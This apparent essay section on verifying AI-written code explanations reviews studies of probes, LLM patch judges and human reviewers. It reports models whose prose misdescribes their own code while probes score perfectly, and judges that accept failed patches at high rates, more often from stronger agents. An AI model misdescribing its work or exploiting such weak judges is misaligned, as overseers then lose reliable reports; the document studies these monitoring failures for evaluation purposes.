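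An evaluator might want to know whether the program is correct, whether the explanation describes it accurately, or whether the explanation gives the true reason the old version failed. Here the program and the description are correct, but the reason is false. The old version already returned `None` for an empty list, because its loop never ran. It failed because it compared the first item with itself and returned it as a repeat.

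Passing both tests shows that the program is correct on two lists. The only part of the explanation this supports is "handles the empty list". A version that stored earlier items in a set would also pass, but it would run in linear time and would not compare items in pairs.

Someone can check the reason by undoing one edit at a time. Both tests still pass without the check for an empty list, but the first test fails again when `range(i + 1)` is restored. This shows which edit mattered, though not why. The true reason also implies that the old version returns the first item of any non-empty list, and running the old code on `[5, 6]` does give 5. Undoing edits separately can be much harder in a large patch, where they may depend on each other.

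### Turning a sentence into a check

Before writing an assertion for "handles the empty list", someone has to decide what "handles" means. In the task above, the function should return `None`, while another function might have to raise an error. Writing the assertion is a form of translation, and it can go wrong in the same way as a translation into Lean. For example, a test that checks only that the function doesn't crash would be too weak.

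Assertions about the output can't check whether the function "runs in quadratic time", but a test could count comparisons instead. On a list of $n$ different items, the function makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 items and 1,999,000 for 2,000. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work, as expected for quadratic time. But the count depends on the inputs, since a list that starts with two equal items takes one comparison however long it is. Establishing the bound for every list requires analysing the loops.

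*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) uses twelve claims of this sort about short programs. The table lists six, with one possible check for each.

| Claim | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Handles empty input | Run the program on an empty input |
| Handles duplicates | Run it on an input with repeated items |
| Changes its input | Compare the input before and after a run |
| Loop structure | Parse the code |
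| Time complexity | Count operations at several sizes, or analyse the loops |
| Class of algorithm, such as greedy | Read the code |

### A perfect probe and the wrong explanation

Checking each sentence separately takes work, so it would be convenient to look inside the model that writes the explanation instead. A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token from that token and the text before it. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states. Ananthula and Kumarappan average the hidden states over the explanation and train a probe to predict a verified label, such as the program's time complexity. They train the language model at the same time, so that its hidden states make the label easier to predict. In simplified form, the loss is

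$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{probe}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ measures how well the model predicts the next token, $L_{\text{probe}}$ measures the probe's errors, and $\lambda$ is a weight.

The training worked very well as measured by the probe, which was right 98.6% of the time on average across the twelve claims, compared with 28.6% when the model trained without the second term. Accuracy rose most on detailed claims. It rose from 13.4% to 99.0% for the class of algorithm, and from 77.4% to 98.8% for whether the program changes its input.

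Ananthula and Kumarappan found that the explanations were still wrong in later runs with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, where the probe reached 100%. The model also writes its claims as short tags, and those were nearly always right. For a program that performs selection sort, the tags correctly gave quadratic time, but the prose was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", followed by a claim of linear time. For a program that tests whether a number is prime, the prose described a binary search. About 18% of the explanations stated the right time complexity, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

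The probe can still succeed because the hidden states depend on the code as well as the explanation, so they can contain a fact missing from the explanation.

Giving the probe's loss more weight doesn't help, because nothing in that loss compares the explanation with the program. The loss is low whenever the probe predicts the right label from the hidden states, whatever the explanation says. The loss and its gradient also fall almost to zero early in training, so even multiplying them by 10,000 changes the model very little. Ananthula and Kumarappan tried six weights from 1 to 10,000. The probe was perfect at every weight, and the accuracy of the prose stayed between 20% and 30% with no clear trend.

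However, the training data deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs, so $L_{\text{text}}$ rewarded the model for writing the wrong explanation. This is probably why its complexity claims did worse than guessing. The experiment can't show how often an ordinary model misdescribes its code, but it shows that a probe can be perfect while the explanation is entirely wrong, so probe accuracy isn't evidence that the prose is right.

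The models were also tiny by current standards. The GPT-2 version has 124 million parameters, and training from the pretrained model gave no better explanations than training from scratch. That result provides little evidence about models thousands of times larger.

Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest reinforcement learning as a remedy, rewarding the model when a program confirms the claim it writes. But in their experiment the tags were already about 98% correct while the prose was wrong, so rewarding correct tags could have improved very little. The reward would have to depend on claims extracted from the prose.

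### Swapping explanations under Lean's labels

A Lean test in the same paper shows what a probe trained on explanations responds to. It uses very short proofs, such as these two.

```lean
-- Lean accepts this proof.
example (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  exact And.intro hp hq

-- Lean rejects this one, because hp proves only p.
example (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  exact hp
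```

Each proof in the training set has a label from Lean and a one-sentence explanation of why it works or fails. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained one probe on the hidden states of the explanations and another on those of the proofs. They then built 200 test cases with the explanations swapped, pairing correct proofs with criticisms and broken proofs with endorsements.

The explanation probe always followed the explanation, and the proof probe always followed the proof. The explanation probe would therefore approve a broken proof if the explanation beside it was favourable, even though the probe was trained on labels from Lean. The explanations came from pools of four or five paraphrases each, so this probe may only have learned to recognise stock phrases. Even on ordinary examples, the model trained with it wrote the correct verdict only 64% of the time, although the probe itself was always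 right.

A prose verifier that is given only the explanation has the same limitation. If the verifier is also given the code, an evaluator can test it by swapping in a different explanation and leaving the code unchanged. The verdict on whether the program is correct should stay the same, while the verdict on whether the explanation describes the program should change.

### Judges of patches, measured against tests

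Most research on model judges in software engineering concerns code rather than explanations of it. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies available by August 2025. Of these, 27 had models judge generated code and five had them judge patches. Eight covered summaries of code, and only one covered explanations of vulnerabilities. Some studies count in more than one group.

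*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows how a judge's errors change when the work it judges changes. Li collected patches for the same 250 SWE-bench Verified issues from 35 versions of a simple coding agent, each built on a different model or configuration. Three judges saw each issue and patch, but not the tests or the agent's own account of its work. Li measured the judges' errors against the test results.

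| Judge | False acceptance, median and range | False rejection, median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 22.2% |

The ranges are across the 35 agents, and some of the extremes are based on few failed patches. On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents more often than those from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. This resembles the shift from weak to strong generators that Gupta and Joshi cite. Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, though on the same 250 issues.

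Unfair tests could explain some of these apparent false acceptances. Li gave GPT-5.5 the developers' fix and the tests and had it review a sample. It disputed 23% of the test failures that most judges had accepted, but it did so no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Adjusting for the disputed labels lowered the average false acceptance rates by only two to four points. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human review of these patches has been completed.

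### A calibration that goes out of date

Suppose a team measures a judge's error rates on the current version of an agent and uses them to correct the next version's score. Let $a_0$ and $r_0$ be the false acceptance and false rejection rates on the old version, $a_1$ and $r_1$ those on the new one, and $\theta$ the new version's true success rate. With the Rogan-Gladen formula, the corrected score is too high by

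$$\frac{(a_1-a_0)(1-\theta) - (r_1-r_0)\,\theta}{1-a_0-r_0}.$$

The numerator is the effect of the change in error rates, and the denominator magnifies it. For example, suppose an old version solves 65% of its tasks and a new one solves 70%. The judge's false acceptance rate is 50% on the old version and 60% on the new one, while its false rejection rate falls from 20% to 15%. The judge then passes 69.5% of the old patches and 77.5% of the new ones, a gain of 8 points when the true gain is 5. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives $(0.775 - 0.5)/0.3$, or about 92%, which raises the apparent gain to 27 points.

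Li's results resemble this example. For 20 pairs of successive versions and three judges, the raw difference in judged scores was wrong by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting it with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons. Sampling noise alone would have caused some of this increase. In simulations where the judge's errors didn't depend on the version, the correction multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

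Even uncorrected scores can mislead a team deciding whether to release a version. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's scores showed a statistically clear improvement that could not be confirmed with the tests. One change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed its test results (down 0.4 points), but its scores from two judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

A team can avoid the problem by labelling a fresh sample from both versions. With tests run on 80 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide on average. Adding the judge's verdicts on the other tasks narrowed it to 14.2, so the judge saved very little testing.

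### Does the agent's own account sway the judge?

Li also tested whether an explanation makes a judge more likely to accept a bad patch. For 21 agents and 100 issues, the judges saw the patch alone, the patch with the agent's final message, or the patch with a message that the same agent wrote about another issue.

| Judge | Change in false acceptance with the agent's message | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
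| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Replacing the right message with the unrelated one made no clear difference either. The judges seem to have relied on the patch and largely ignored the message. That is reassuring for anyone who wants a verdict on the code, but Li didn't ask the judges whether the message matched the patch, so we don't know if they would have noticed a mismatch. A prose verifier also couldn't rely on the patch instead.

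### Patches that pass the test and fail review

People can judge things about a patch that its tests don't cover, such as whether it removes the cause of a bug or only hides the symptom. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), engineers at Google reviewed 115 model-written patches for 48 bugs. Every patch passed the test that reproduced its bug. Three reviewers labelled each patch valid or invalid and resolved disagreements together. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same patches using the same written requirements for each bug. The counts below were calculated from the published results.

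| | People: valid | People: invalid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge: valid | 41 | 22 |
| Judge: invalid | 3 | 49 |

The reviewers rejected 71 of the 115 patches (62%), even though all of them had passed. A rejected patch wasn't necessarily a wrong program, because the requirements could also cover where a fix belongs or how to write it. The judge's false rejection rate was 7%, but its false acceptance rate was 31%. Its kappa with the reviewers was 0.57 on all the patches and 0.75 on the 81 where the reviewers had agreed from the start.

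Agreement depended heavily on the written requirements. When three people each wrote their own requirements for an earlier set of 52 patches, their kappa was only 0.31. Three new reviewers who shared the same requirements reached 0.66. For the main study, a model drafted the requirements, and people had to edit 44 of the 50 drafts, often because a draft demanded more than a correct fix needs. The judge's kappa was 0.57 with the edited requirements, 0.38 with the unedited drafts, and 0.39 when it was shown the developers' fix instead of any requirements.

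Shi and colleagues also ran the judge on 504 patches that passed the reproducing test, and it rejected 219. It rejected about a quarter of those 219 for not addressing the root cause, for example because they suppressed the error report. The judge was sometimes wrong, and rejected five patches for compilation errors although they had compiled and run.

### People and models on explanations of failures

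There is much less direct evidence on explanations. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had 12 people with a software background label 24 explanations of why a program had failed. GPT-5 mini wrote the explanations, three for each of eight bugs, and the participants could see a short description of the true cause. Three models judged the same explanations. The agreement column compares the models' labels with those of individual participants.

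| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by models | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

The figures don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the models can reliably replace people on the first three criteria. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with people 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time on the four criteria, above the models' average on every one. Kappa, calculated from the published shares for each model and criterion, lies between about −0.02 and 0.16.

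The models may be better than that suggests, because the sample gave them little chance to show any skill. The published vote splits imply that, for every explanation, at least half of the participants gave a pass on each of the first three criteria. The sample therefore had no explanation that most people rejected on those criteria, so the study can't show whether a model would catch a bad one. The participants also often disagreed with each other, and were unanimous about the causal chain for only four of the 24 explanations.

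Porbeck and colleagues also used execution to test whether better explanations are more useful. For 12 bugs, they generated explanations from different combinations of debugging information, scored them on six criteria, and asked a model to fix each bug with the explanation in its prompt. A fix succeeded if it passed the test that had failed. The table gives success rates for explanations based on three pieces of information and for those based on all eight.

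| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |

This kind of anchor is promising because the test result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose. But an easy bug is probably easier to explain and to fix, so the two quarters may differ mainly in how hard their bugs are. They may also differ in the information behind the explanations. A fairer comparison would keep the bug and the information fixed and swap in an explanation of another bug, as Li did with the agents' messages.

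Even a successful swap test would show only that an explanation is useful, and a useful explanation can still be false. Someone could wrongly blame the failure of `first_repeat` on the missing check for an empty list, but also mention that the inner loop should stop at `i`. A model that followed this advice would fix the bug, and the test would pass.
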